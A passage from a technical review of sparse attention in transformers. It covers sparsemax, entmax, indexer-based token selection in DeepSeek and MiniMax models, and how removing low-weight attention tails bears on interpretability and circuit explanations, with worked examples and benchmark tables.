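2. For each k, compute the threshold that would make the top k weights sum to one: τ = (sum of the top k scores − 1)/k. This gives 0 for k = 1, 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.3 for k = 3.
3. Take the largest k whose lowest kept score is above its threshold. With k = 3 the lowest score, 0.1, is below 0.3. With k = 2 it is 0.8, which is above 0.4.
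4. Subtract 0.4 from every score and replace negative results with zero. The weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

| Function | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the third token's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its softmax weight rises from 0.18 to 0.21, but the sparsemax weights stay the same. With sparsemax, the third token has no effect on the head's output until its score passes 0.4.

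### Entmax

Entmax is a family of functions that includes both softmax and sparsemax. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, give its formula for a score s as

weight = max((α − 1)s − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ again makes the weights sum to one. Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and the function approaches softmax as α approaches 1.

Entmax always gives a token zero weight if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest, because no weight can exceed one. That distance is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for α = 1.5. If a million tokens each score 3 below the best one, entmax with α = 1.5 gives them all zero weight. Softmax gives each of them 5% of the best token's weight, so together they get almost 50,000 times its weight.

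But entmax does not force a head to be sparse. If all scores are equal, every token gets the same weight whatever the value of α, so a head can still average over a whole text to count words. Top-k truncation would break such a head. Entmax removes only the weight that softmax must give to low-scoring tokens, and training determines how many tokens score highly.

Correia, Niculae and Martins used this in translation models in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019). Each head learned its own α. The models translated about as well as softmax models, and some heads stayed close to softmax while others became much sparser. This suggests that the right amount of spread differs between heads. However, the sentences used in translation are very short by current standards.

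Entmax saves little computation by itself, because a model must compute all the scores before it knows which weights are zero. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the text into chunks and apply entmax to one summary key per chunk. The model then applies softmax to the individual tokens in the chunks that remain. After continued training with this method, the model skipped 75% of the attention with accuracy comparable to full attention. The remaining 25% is large enough that a good deal of low-weight attention may survive within the chosen chunks.

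### Texts longer than those in training

In theory, entmax should help a model handle texts longer than those it saw in training, because added tokens with low scores take no weight from the useful ones. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which entmax kept attention concentrated and improved performance on long texts.

A controlled comparison was less favourable to entmax. In *Screening Is Enough*, Nakanishi (2026) trained 12 versions of a 353-million-parameter transformer on texts of 4,096 tokens. The versions differed only in their attention mechanism, and one used entmax. Nakanishi then tested whether each version could handle longer texts, both by keeping its perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL) low and by looking up a six-digit number in a list. Only one version, which did not use entmax, did both.

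The successful mechanism, called screening, rates each token separately. It computes a similarity s between −1 and 1 and converts it to a weight:

weight = max(1 − (1 − s)/r, 0)²

The model learns the width r. With r = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.64, and any similarity of 0.5 or less gives zero. Unlike entmax weights, these weights need not sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight of zero.

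That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because a version with squared ReLU attention also weights tokens independently, and it failed too. Screening also handles distance and position in its own way. Nakanishi trained only one model of each kind, so the comparison is weak evidence for ranking models with similar results. But it suggests that exact zeros alone are not enough to make a model work beyond its training length.

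### How an indexer chooses tokens

The largest models without a full tail use a learned selector. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one called the lightning indexer. It is a small network with its own queries and keys, and it gives each earlier token the score

index score = w₁ max(q₁·k, 0) + w₂ max(q₂·k, 0) + …

with one term for each indexer head. The queries q and the head weights w come from the current token, and the key k comes from the earlier one. Here is an invented example with two indexer heads, weighted 1 and 0.5:

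| Token | Dot products | After replacing negatives with zero | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −2 | 3, 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| C | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

If the model keeps two tokens, it keeps A and B. The main attention heads then apply ordinary softmax to those two, which renormalises their weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps 2,048 tokens per query, or 1.6% of a 128K-token text, and all the heads in a layer share one selection. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it takes much less compute than full attention because it has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers.

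The model's usual loss cannot train the indexer, because a small change in an index score normally leaves the selection unchanged. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to match the main attention weights, summed over all heads and rescaled to sum to one for each query.

DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a finished model with full attention. For the first 1,000 steps, it trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 944 billion tokens. In this second stage, the indexer's loss covered only the selected tokens, so it did not directly penalise the indexer for missing an important one.

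DeepSeek saw no substantial drop in its sparse model's performance on short or long tasks compared with V3.1-Terminus. In an independent test of reasoning over long texts, V3.2-Exp, the experimental release with the same architecture, scored four points higher. But the sparse model was trained on 944 billion more tokens than the checkpoint it started from, and this extra training could hide some damage from the missing tail.

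### Sparse models that keep a summary

Two other DeepSeek designs keep a summary of the text, so they are weaker tests of having no tail. Native Sparse Attention, published in 2025, combines attention to compressed versions of all blocks, to the individual tokens in selected blocks, and to a window of recent tokens. The scores of the compressed blocks determine which blocks the model reads in full. Fu, Wang and Li (2026) note in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* that it scored higher on average than its full-attention baseline on general and long-text benchmarks. But this is only an average, and the compressed blocks could supply much of what a diffuse head would have collected.

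*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar mixture split across layers. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects 512 entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, or 1,024 in V4-Pro. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens individually.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 21 layers that select which entries to read and 20 that read a summary of the whole text. With a million tokens of context, each selecting layer reads 0.2% of its 250,000 entries, while each summary layer reads about 7,800 entries. Because almost half of its layers read a summary of the whole text, the model can still form broad averages.

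The V4-Flash base model has fewer parameters than the V3.2 base model but scores higher on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. This result is only weak evidence about the tail, because V3.2 also uses sparse attention and the two models differ in training data, optimiser and other parts of their design. V4-Flash was also trained with full attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens.

### A matched comparison from MiniMax

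In the cleanest comparison, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*) trained three models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. The first used full attention throughout. The second prepared its indexer during the first 40 billion tokens, then switched to sparse attention. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and was converted to sparse attention over the remaining 400 billion.

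The sparse models have no summary of the skipped tokens. Their 64 query heads form four groups of 16, and each group selects its own blocks. The indexer scores every token, gives each block of 128 tokens its highest token score, and selects 16 blocks, always including the one with the current token. A query can therefore read up to 2,048 tokens, as in V3.2, but many of them may be low-weight neighbours of an important token.

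The full model and the model trained sparse almost from the start had nearly identical losses throughout training. Many standard benchmarks are poor tests of sparse attention because the selection keeps every token in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. RULER is more informative because it uses longer texts. At 32,000 tokens, the full model scored 75.0, the model trained sparse from early on scored 77.5, and the converted model scored 75.7. At 8,000 tokens, they scored 79.8, 84.2 and 77.2 respectively.

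Lai and colleagues trained the converted model on about 140 billion more tokens of long texts and tested it at 128,000 tokens, where each query can read 1.6% of the text:

| Task | Full attention | Converted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, all tasks | 72.0 | 72.1 | +0.1 |
| RULER, several needles | 96.6 | 98.9 | +2.2 |
| RULER, common and frequent words | 46.4 | 45.0 | −1.4 |
| RULER, variable tracking | 97.8 | 96.8 | −1.0 |
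| RULER, questions about documents | 47.8 | 46.8 | −1.0 |
| HELMET, learning from many examples | 70.4 | 72.8 | +2.4 |
| HELMET, ranking and using retrieved passages | 34.6 | 32.5 | −2.1 |

The results roughly match what the planted-token model predicts, with a gain on finding facts and a loss on counting words. But the differences are small enough to be chance, and the gain on learning from many examples fits the prediction less well. The model lost surprisingly little on word extraction, where exact top-k attention did serious damage when applied to a model without retraining. However, the full model gets fewer than half of these answers right, so its score had less room to fall than that of a model that counts well.

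A sparse model can also do badly because of how it was trained to select tokens. In tests on a smaller model, Lai and colleagues trained one version's indexer only through the model's usual loss, by adding an extra output from the indexer to each layer. This version did well on short tasks and poorly on long-text retrieval. A version whose indexer only learned to imitate the main attention improved at retrieval but got worse on short tasks. Combining the two training signals worked best. All three versions could read the same number of tokens, so the first version's poor retrieval is not evidence that the task needs a tail.

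### An indexer with 60% overlap

The selectors in these models miss some of the tokens with the largest weights. Xiu and colleagues compared the lightning indexer's choices in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with the exact top-k tokens of each head. On 128,000-token texts from HELMET, with ten examples per dataset, they found an average overlap of about 60%. So if the model keeps 2,048 tokens, it misses roughly 800 of a typical head's top 2,048 and keeps the same number of lower-weight tokens instead.

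This is probably less bad than it sounds, partly because all heads in a layer share one selection, so the indexer cannot match them all if they prefer different tokens. If two heads have half of their top tokens in common, even the best shared selection would overlap with each head's own list by only 75% on average.

The overlap also counts all tokens equally. If the true top five tokens have weights of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, a selector that finds the first three gets 60% of the tokens but 89% of their combined weight. Lai and colleagues measured both for the indexer in their converted model and found that it recovered a larger share of the weight than of the blocks.

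The "exact" top-k may also be a poor standard of comparison. During sparse training, a head's score for a token affects the output only if the indexer selects that token. Training therefore does little to keep the scores of unselected tokens accurate, and some tokens may be in the exact top-k by accident.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp still performs well on HELMET, which Xiu and colleagues attribute to its large size. Its indexer drops many tokens with fairly high attention weights and keeps many with lower ones, so its success is evidence that a trained model can tolerate an approximate selection. It is not a test of exact top-k attention and doesn't show where in the ranking the useful tokens stop.

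### Adapting an existing model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so others have adapted existing ones. Xiu and colleagues took a version of Llama-3-8B that could handle long texts but had not been trained to follow instructions. They gave it the same instruction training as the published model, but with exact top-k attention that kept 1% of the tokens. With top-k decoding on texts of about 8,000 tokens, where 1% is about 80 tokens, the new model did significantly better than the published one. The instruction data was the same for both, so extra examples cannot explain the gain.

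The new model also had lower attention entropy on most measures. Entropy is a measure of spread:

entropy = −(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + αₙ log αₙ)

If a head divides its weight equally among 100 tokens, the entropy is log 100 = 4.6, and for 50 tokens it is 3.9. Lower entropy means the heads concentrated their weight on fewer tokens, so truncation removed less of it. The improvement is therefore evidence about heads that training had changed. The published model, whose attention was more diffuse, did worse under the same truncation.

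Zhou and colleagues made a much smaller change. They kept long-range attention only for the 15% of heads that scored highest on a retrieval test. The other heads can read only the first 4 tokens and the latest 8,192. The title of their paper describes the conversion as taking a hundred training steps, although the second of its two stages alone took about 600.

In the first stage, they froze the model and trained an indexer for each retrieval head, using keys and queries with only 16 entries. In the second, they trained the whole sparse model to reproduce the original's probabilities for its ten likeliest next tokens. While generating text, each retrieval head keeps enough tokens to cover 90% of the weight estimated by its indexer. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on RULER texts of 64,000 tokens:

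| Task | Full attention | 90% coverage | Fixed 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 86.2 | 85.5 | 70.5 |
| Common words | 65.3 | 65.1 | 59.9 |
| Frequent words | 84.0 | 81.4 | 62.0 |
| Variable tracking | 96.8 | 94.6 | 69.6 |
| Needles among many similar ones | 99.7 | 98.6 | 50.7 |

The coverage rule lost less than a point on average. On the last task, the fixed budget of 4,096 tokens lost half the score, even though the retrieval heads in one layer kept only about 3,300 tokens on average under the coverage rule. This is probably because some queries need far more tokens than the average.

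The coverage rule also matched full attention on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, scoring 86.7% on each, while the fixed budget scored 80%. AIME solutions can be up to 32,000 tokens long, so sparse attention affects most of the text. On RULER, by contrast, the retrieval heads process the long prompt with full attention.

Retraining explains only part of the RULER result. Razor Attention, which uses the same share of retrieval heads but no training, averaged 85.1. Even before retraining, most of this model's heads evidently did not need detailed access to distant text for these tasks.

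### Dispensable and unused

A tail is dispensable if some retrained model can do the task without it, and unused if removing it from the original model changes nothing that matters. The experiments in this section test whether the tail is dispensable, but to explain an existing model, we need to know whether its tail is unused.

The counting example from earlier shows how the two can differ. In the text B A B A A B A A B A, one model finds the more common letter with a single head that weights all ten tokens equally. If we keep only two of those tokens, the model can easily give the wrong answer.

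A second model reads two positions per layer, the current one and an earlier one, and adds up their counts. At the last token, the calculation goes like this:

| Layer | Positions read | Part of the text covered | Count of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 9 | 9 to 10 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 10 and 8 | 7 to 10 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 10 and 6 | 3 to 10 | 5 and 3 |
| 4 | 10 and 2 | 1 to 10 | 6 and 4 |

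No head in the second model has a tail, and top-k truncation with k = 2 would not affect it. Both models answer correctly. If retraining turned the first model into the second, the tail would be dispensable, even though the first model had used it. Four narrow heads in different layers would do what one diffuse head did before.

Large models can connect many positions indirectly, even when each query attends to only a few tokens. If a query attends to 2,048 tokens, and each of those attended to 2,048 others in the layer below, two layers can connect the query to about 4 million positions. This may be how the MiniMax model can still count words, though the benchmark scores can't confirm it.

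Seeger and colleagues found a similar result for eviction. A model trained with a small cache learned to find a hidden fact that a copy trained with full attention usually missed.

Training can change the attention that a selector is supposed to imitate. When Lai and colleagues let the indexer's loss affect the rest of the model, scores on short tasks gradually fell. They think the model was reducing that loss by simplifying its attention instead of improving the indexer. They stopped this by keeping the indexer's loss from updating the rest of the model, as DeepSeek does. But the usual loss still trains the rest of the model to work with the sparse selection.

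Training can also succeed when the removed tokens aren't chosen for their low weights. Fu and colleagues trained models of around a billion parameters in which a router assigns each token to a few heads, and a head can read only the tokens assigned to it. With 8 of 32 heads active for each token, each head can read about a quarter of the text. The router doesn't compare the query with the earlier tokens, so it may remove tokens that would have had large weights. These models can still outperform models with the same number of parameters and all heads active.

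Training did not remove the benefit of choosing tokens by content. Lai and colleagues also trained a model with the same budget as their sparse model that always read the first block and the latest tokens. It was worse at predicting text from agent tasks throughout training. This is some evidence that the tokens the sparse model skips are less useful than the ones it selects.

The more a model is retrained, the weaker the evidence it provides about the original. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on 944 billion more tokens, so it may compute many things differently from its predecessor. Zhou and colleagues' conversion took a few hundred steps and trained the model to reproduce the original's predictions, which left less opportunity for new mechanisms to form. Their result is better evidence that the original was already close to working without most of its long-range attention, but even a short conversion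 can make heads more focused or strengthen a backup mechanism.

A further difficulty is that sparsemax and entmax change the attention operation itself, as Yang and Li point out. Their own analysis covers only standard softmax. A head trained with sparsemax has scores suited to sparsemax, and a softmax head in the same position might not do the same job.

An experimenter can test whether a model uses its attention tail, and whether it can learn to do without it, by training two copies on the same data, one with full attention and one with top-k attention. Truncating attention in both copies at regular intervals during training would show how the damage changes. If the top-k copy recovers and the full-attention copy does not, the original model used the tail but could learn to do without it. If truncation was harmless from the start, the model did not rely on the tail. Switching off individual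 heads in both copies would then help show whether the same heads still matter for the task or whether others have taken over.

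## What a result says about circuit explanations

Suppose a researcher explains a behaviour as one head copying a token to the last position. Three runs of the original model, each changing only that head, can show whether the explanation can safely leave out the head's tail. The first run deletes the tail. The second deletes it and renormalises the remaining weights. The third replaces it with the unweighted average of its value vectors, scaled by the tail's total attention weight.

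### A decision table for one head and one behaviour

| Deletion | Renormalisation | Tail replaced by its average | What the explanation must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Either | Either | Nothing about the tail |
| Harmful | Harmless | Either | The total weight, but not the tail's contents |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | The tail's average |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Individual tail tokens |

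"Harmless" means the prediction changes by no more than a tolerance the researcher chose before the test. A larger change counts as harmful even if it makes the right answer more likely, because the explanation then describes a model that behaves differently from the real one. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability claims that experiments can refute, and choosing the tolerance in advance makes a claim of harmlessness refutable.

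In an invented example based on the sentence about Mary and John, a head's output affects only the gap between the final scores of the two names. If these are the only possible next words, the probability of "Mary" is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). The token "Mary" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, so it adds 2 to the gap. Four tail tokens have weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The table below shows four versions of the head that differ only in the values of these tail tokens, and its last four columns give the probability of "Mary".

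| Head | Tail values | Full attention | Deletion | Renormalisation | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| D | −8, 2, 2, 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

We can explain head A as copying "Mary" at half strength, without mentioning the tail. But we can't say that "Mary" gets all the weight, because renormalising without the tail would double the head's contribution.

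In head B, the tail tokens carry the same value as "Mary". The head needs its full attention weight, but any of these tokens can receive it. Renormalisation greatly helps Gemma-7B, which suggests that the model has at least one head roughly like this.

Head C copies "Mary" and also passes on an average of the other tokens, and this average favours "John". An explanation of the head can describe the average without listing the tokens.

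Head D has the same weights and output as head C, but most of its tail's effect comes from one token with a value of −8. If the researcher keeps that token and averages only the other three, the probability returns to 0.73. The explanation therefore has to name two tokens and can treat the other three as an averaged background.

A failed summary doesn't always mean the last row applies, because the summary itself may be poor. OpenAttention, for example, needed several averages instead of one. Cancellation can also make a deletion look harmless.

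### Why an unchanged answer is not enough

"Mary" stays more likely than "John" in every cell of the example, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would put all four heads in the first row of the decision table and be wrong about three of them. In head C, deletion lowers the probability of "John" from 0.27 to 0.12, so a model that samples its next word from these probabilities would write "John" less than half as often. Accuracy is still the right measure for an explanation of which name the model ranks first, but not of how confident the model is.

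An average over prompts can also hide the few where the tail matters. If truncation changes no answer in 100 prompts, the true rate of changed answers could still be 3%, because a rate of 3% would leave all 100 unchanged about one time in twenty. Testing more prompts of the same kind lowers this upper limit but doesn't show what happens on other kinds of text. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on one dataset. Researchers can address this by applying the decision table to each prompt, reporting the worst cases and limiting the explanation to the kind of text tested.

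Deleting the low-weight tail of one attention head can have little effect even when deleting the tails of all heads does real damage. If deleting the tail of any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads lowered the gap between the right and wrong answers by 0.02, a test of one head would barely detect it. Deleting all the tails would lower the gap by 2.9 if the effects added up. If the effects were the same size but had random signs, the total change would typically be about 0.24.

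Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) observed a similar build-up of error in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They used average attention weights to predict the average vector of each vocabulary entry, layer by layer. The cosine similarity for a single step was typically within a few hundredths of 1. When each step started from the previous prediction, the similarity averaged 0.91 across the layers of GPT-2 and 0.82 across those of Qwen3-14B. Most of the error came from the feed-forward layers, so these figures illustrate how errors accumulate but do not measure the effect of the tail. An explanation that leaves out the tails of 26 heads therefore needs to be tested in a run that removes all 26 tails together.

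When a tail is removed, other heads can compensate, making the tail look unnecessary even though the model was using it. Kamath and colleagues encountered this kind of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to change this completion, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention weights of the other heads. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts to. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also traced redundant paths in GPT-2's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

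A test of the tail can take the same precaution by storing the other heads' attention weights from the original run and reusing them in the truncated one. If the damage appears only when these weights are frozen, the tail had an effect, and other heads were compensating for its loss.

### Tokens that lose the competition

All of these tests remove the tail after softmax has computed the weights. Each weight depends on every score, so the tail tokens have already influenced the remaining weights. Choosing the top k also requires comparing all the scores. An explanation can therefore correctly describe what a head copies without explaining why it copied that token.

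Suppose "Mary" has a score of 8 and 400 other tokens have scores of 0, so "Mary" gets a weight of 0.88. One statement, such as "none of the others is a name", may explain all 400 low scores. Now suppose one of the others is "John", and a feature marking it as a repeated name lowers its score from 8 to 2. Without that feature, the weight of "Mary" would fall to 0.47. With it, "John" gets a weight of about 0.002, and deleting that weight would change almost nothing. But an explanation of why the head attends mostly to "Mary" must include why "John" has a low score.

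Kamath and colleagues split an attention score into one term for each pair of features, which can reveal such effects. A negative term lowers the score and so reduces attention. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others attend if they do not. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the matching heads and lowers it in the others. When the researchers weakened the "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, both kinds of head changed their behaviour and the answer switched from "Yes" to "No". A list of the tokens with the largest weights would omit the negative term. The researchers still have to look for important negative terms by hand.

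Other methods also explain scores through matching features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Scores are high when features of the query and key align within one of these parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head as a weighted sum of rules. Each rule matches one feature followed later by another and makes some output more or less likely.

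An experimenter could test whether the unselected tokens need individual explanations by replacing their keys with keys from another prompt and leaving their values unchanged. If the head still selects the same tokens, a general statement about the unselected ones is probably enough.

### Fine-tuning a model to have smaller circuits

Researchers can train a model to remove the tail of low attention weights instead of explaining it. Draye and colleagues gave each pair of tokens a gate whose probability of opening depends on the dot product of query and key. An open gate leaves the softmax weight unchanged, and a closed one sets it to zero. The method does not rescale the remaining weights, so closing a gate only deletes that pair's contribution.

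Training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a target. The penalty on open gates gets stronger when the loss is below the target and weaker when it is above. An extra training signal keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
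| Connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2 kept far fewer than one connection per query in an average head, so for most queries a typical head reads nothing. Top-k truncation cannot reproduce this, because even k = 1 forces every head to read a token. Attention to the first token almost disappeared from layer 5 onwards. This fits the idea that softmax heads use the first token as a sink when they have nothing to contribute, since heads with gates can close them instead.

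To find circuits, the researchers gave each model pairs of prompts differing in a detail that changes the right answer. One component at a time, they replaced its activity with its activity on the altered prompt, then ranked components by how much this reduced the preference for the right answer. They then counted how many of the top components they needed to preserve 90% of that preference.

GPT-2's circuit for copying a string of letters shrank from 61 heads to 9. GPT-2 also did the Mary and John task and named a year later than a given one, while OLMo completed longer sentences about two people and filled in the documentation of a Python function. On these four tasks, the fine-tuned models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

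The reduction in heads is better evidence of simpler circuits than the reduction in connections is, because the fine-tuned models have about 450 and 230 times fewer connections overall. In a separate analysis of features, using the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the direct influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2.

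The new circuits are poor descriptions of the original model. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after fine-tuning on two tasks and found an overlap of 40 to 50%. Whether this is more than chance would produce depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 20 heads from GPT-2's 144 would overlap by 14% on average, and two sets of 60 by 42%. For individual connections, the overlap was only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

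Draye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the computation instead of just removing unimportant connections, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Their results show that much of the original attention was dispensable, but the original model may still have used it. A circuit found in the fine-tuned model can still suggest which heads to test in the original, using the three runs of the decision table.

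### Sparse attention and influential words

Before circuits became a common form of explanation, researchers hoped that sparse attention would identify the few words behind a model's decision. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on two sentiment tasks and one topic task. They trained recurrent networks and transformers using softmax, sparsemax or an attention function with adjustable sparsity. They measured a word's influence by removing the word or by calculating how strongly the output responded to small changes in its vector.

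Even when attention selected few positions, influence remained spread over many words. On film reviews, the correlation between attention weight and a word's influence fell as attention became sparser, probably because attention weights apply to internal vectors that already mix information from many words. Meister and colleagues scored this mixing from 0, for a single influential word, to 1, for equal influence from all words. On the film reviews, the transformer scored 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax.

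These measures of influence are also flawed, so a weak correlation does not prove that attention is uninformative. But the result limits what researchers can conclude from a circuit. To attribute an answer to the word "Mary", and not just to its position, they have to trace the information back through the earlier layers.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable result for tasks in which one known segment of the input determines the label. The attention weight on that segment passed a threshold in over 10% more cases with sparsemax than with ordinary attention. In these tasks, it is known where the attention should go, which is usually not true of text classification.

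### Replacing attention weights with constants

A head might not need to choose different tokens for different texts. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many texts, so the weight between any two positions was the same for every text. The value vectors still depended on the text. The experiments used BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with a small classifier trained on top of each frozen model.

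Using constant attention weights in every head lowered scores on six tasks by 8% on average, while doing so in half of the heads usually did little or no damage. Models with higher original scores lost more. For the smaller RoBERTa model, a control with all heads switched off gives a floor for judging the loss. The last column shows the share of the gap between this floor and the original score that remains with constant weights, calculated from the rounded scores.

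| Task | Original | Constant weights | Heads off | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

For named entities, nearly all the benefit of attention comes from mixing in nearby tokens in a fixed pattern, while for inference between sentences, constant weights are barely better than no attention. The average drop of 8% doesn't show this difference because the floor is so high on several tasks.

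The damage was also greater when the models had to predict masked words, the task they were originally trained on. Their loss rose by 1 to 1.5, from around 2. Hassid and colleagues think this happened because the models were too specialised in this task to adapt, not because the task requires more attention. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task, whose loss rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA's loss started at 3.51, so it had less room to rise.

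Constant weights keep the tail, because they usually spread weight over several tokens. Averaging gives even a focused head a tail if the head attends to different positions in different texts. The method therefore tests whether a head's choice of tokens depends on the text, not whether its low-weight tokens matter.

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) connects this question to diffuse attention. In a language model with 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues fixed the quarter of heads whose weights varied least between texts. These heads spread their weight more evenly than other heads in the same layers and put less of it on the latest 64 tokens (19% versus 41%).

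When Li and colleagues fixed these heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training, perplexity ended about 0.7% higher than with ordinary attention. When they fixed a quarter of the heads after training, it rose by 8.2%. Most of that increase was therefore avoidable if the rest of the model had time to adapt, but the finished model did rely on the variation in its attention weights. Fixing half of the heads midway raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%. The heads evidently still collect some useful information when their weights cannot change with the text.

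Adler and colleagues found that constant attention becomes less adequate as a model trains. For each pair of vocabulary entries, they computed the average attention from one to the other. They then predicted each head's output from the tokens present in a text, ignoring their order. They used these predictions in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, but only at positions occupied by the 1,000 most common vocabulary entries, which were roughly 65% of all positions.

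For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement hardly changed the loss. The gap between the losses with and without it then widened sharply around when induction heads form, and kept growing until the end of training. The three finished models had similar losses with the replacement, although the larger ones were better when left intact. The larger models' advantage therefore comes mainly from processing that depends on the particular text. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) also attributes most of the disadvantage of fixed attention to its inability to form induction heads. Hassid and colleagues' results on BERT-style classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how current language models use attention.

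### Increasing attention to useful tokens

If attention weight measured importance, giving useful tokens more of it might improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation. Some evidence suggested these tokens were useful. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions usually harmed predictions more than replacing the same number of other words. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries also did less damage than adding random words.

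Dangal and Shakya then added up to 2 to the scores of these tokens in every head. The largest addition raised the weight on them at a distance of five tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. They improved at short distances in OPT-1.3B but got worse at longer ones, with no net gain. They got worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but that result rests on only two runs. The researchers conclude that these tokens help through the information stored in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive, and warn that caches such as H2O may therefore discard useful vectors.

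The experiment is good evidence that a token's attention weight does not always match its importance. It is weaker evidence that the existing weights do not matter, because they may already be close to the best level, and the intervention also took weight from other tokens. The intervention may also have been too weak. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a rise of at most 24% is surprisingly small unless the targeted tokens already held most of the weight. The researchers did not check how much the weight changed at longer distances.

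### Splitting heads into simpler units

A head may have a complicated tail because it does several jobs at once. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small units to replace each attention layer. Each unit computes attention weights over the earlier tokens but produces a single number that scales one fixed output direction. A layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads, while its replacement has about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active for each token.

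Many units are narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you" and is split almost equally between two heads of the original model. About a quarter of the units are spread over several heads. Removing the tail of one head could therefore look harmless because it damages only part of a unit, which is a specific example of the objection that small effects add up.

Other units respond to a theme. In Llama-3.1-8B, one unit attends from every later token to earlier words about the presidency. If a diffuse head contained several such units, it might seem to need a long list of tokens to describe it, when a few themes would describe it better. When a result matches the last row of the decision table, researchers should therefore look for simpler units before concluding that the head has no short explanation.

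The decomposition has limits. Groups of units share queries and keys, so it is unclear whether each unit can be understood alone. The replacement also leaves some of the original output unexplained, and most of its units are inactive. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2025) describes a related method, multitoken transcoders, in which each feature has its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. One feature can therefore represent a function shared by several heads.

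He and colleagues make the layer sparse by limiting the number of active units, not the number of tokens each unit attends to. Each unit still uses softmax and has its own tail of low-weight tokens. A unit outputs a single number, so the three runs of the decision table are as easy to interpret for a unit as for the invented heads.
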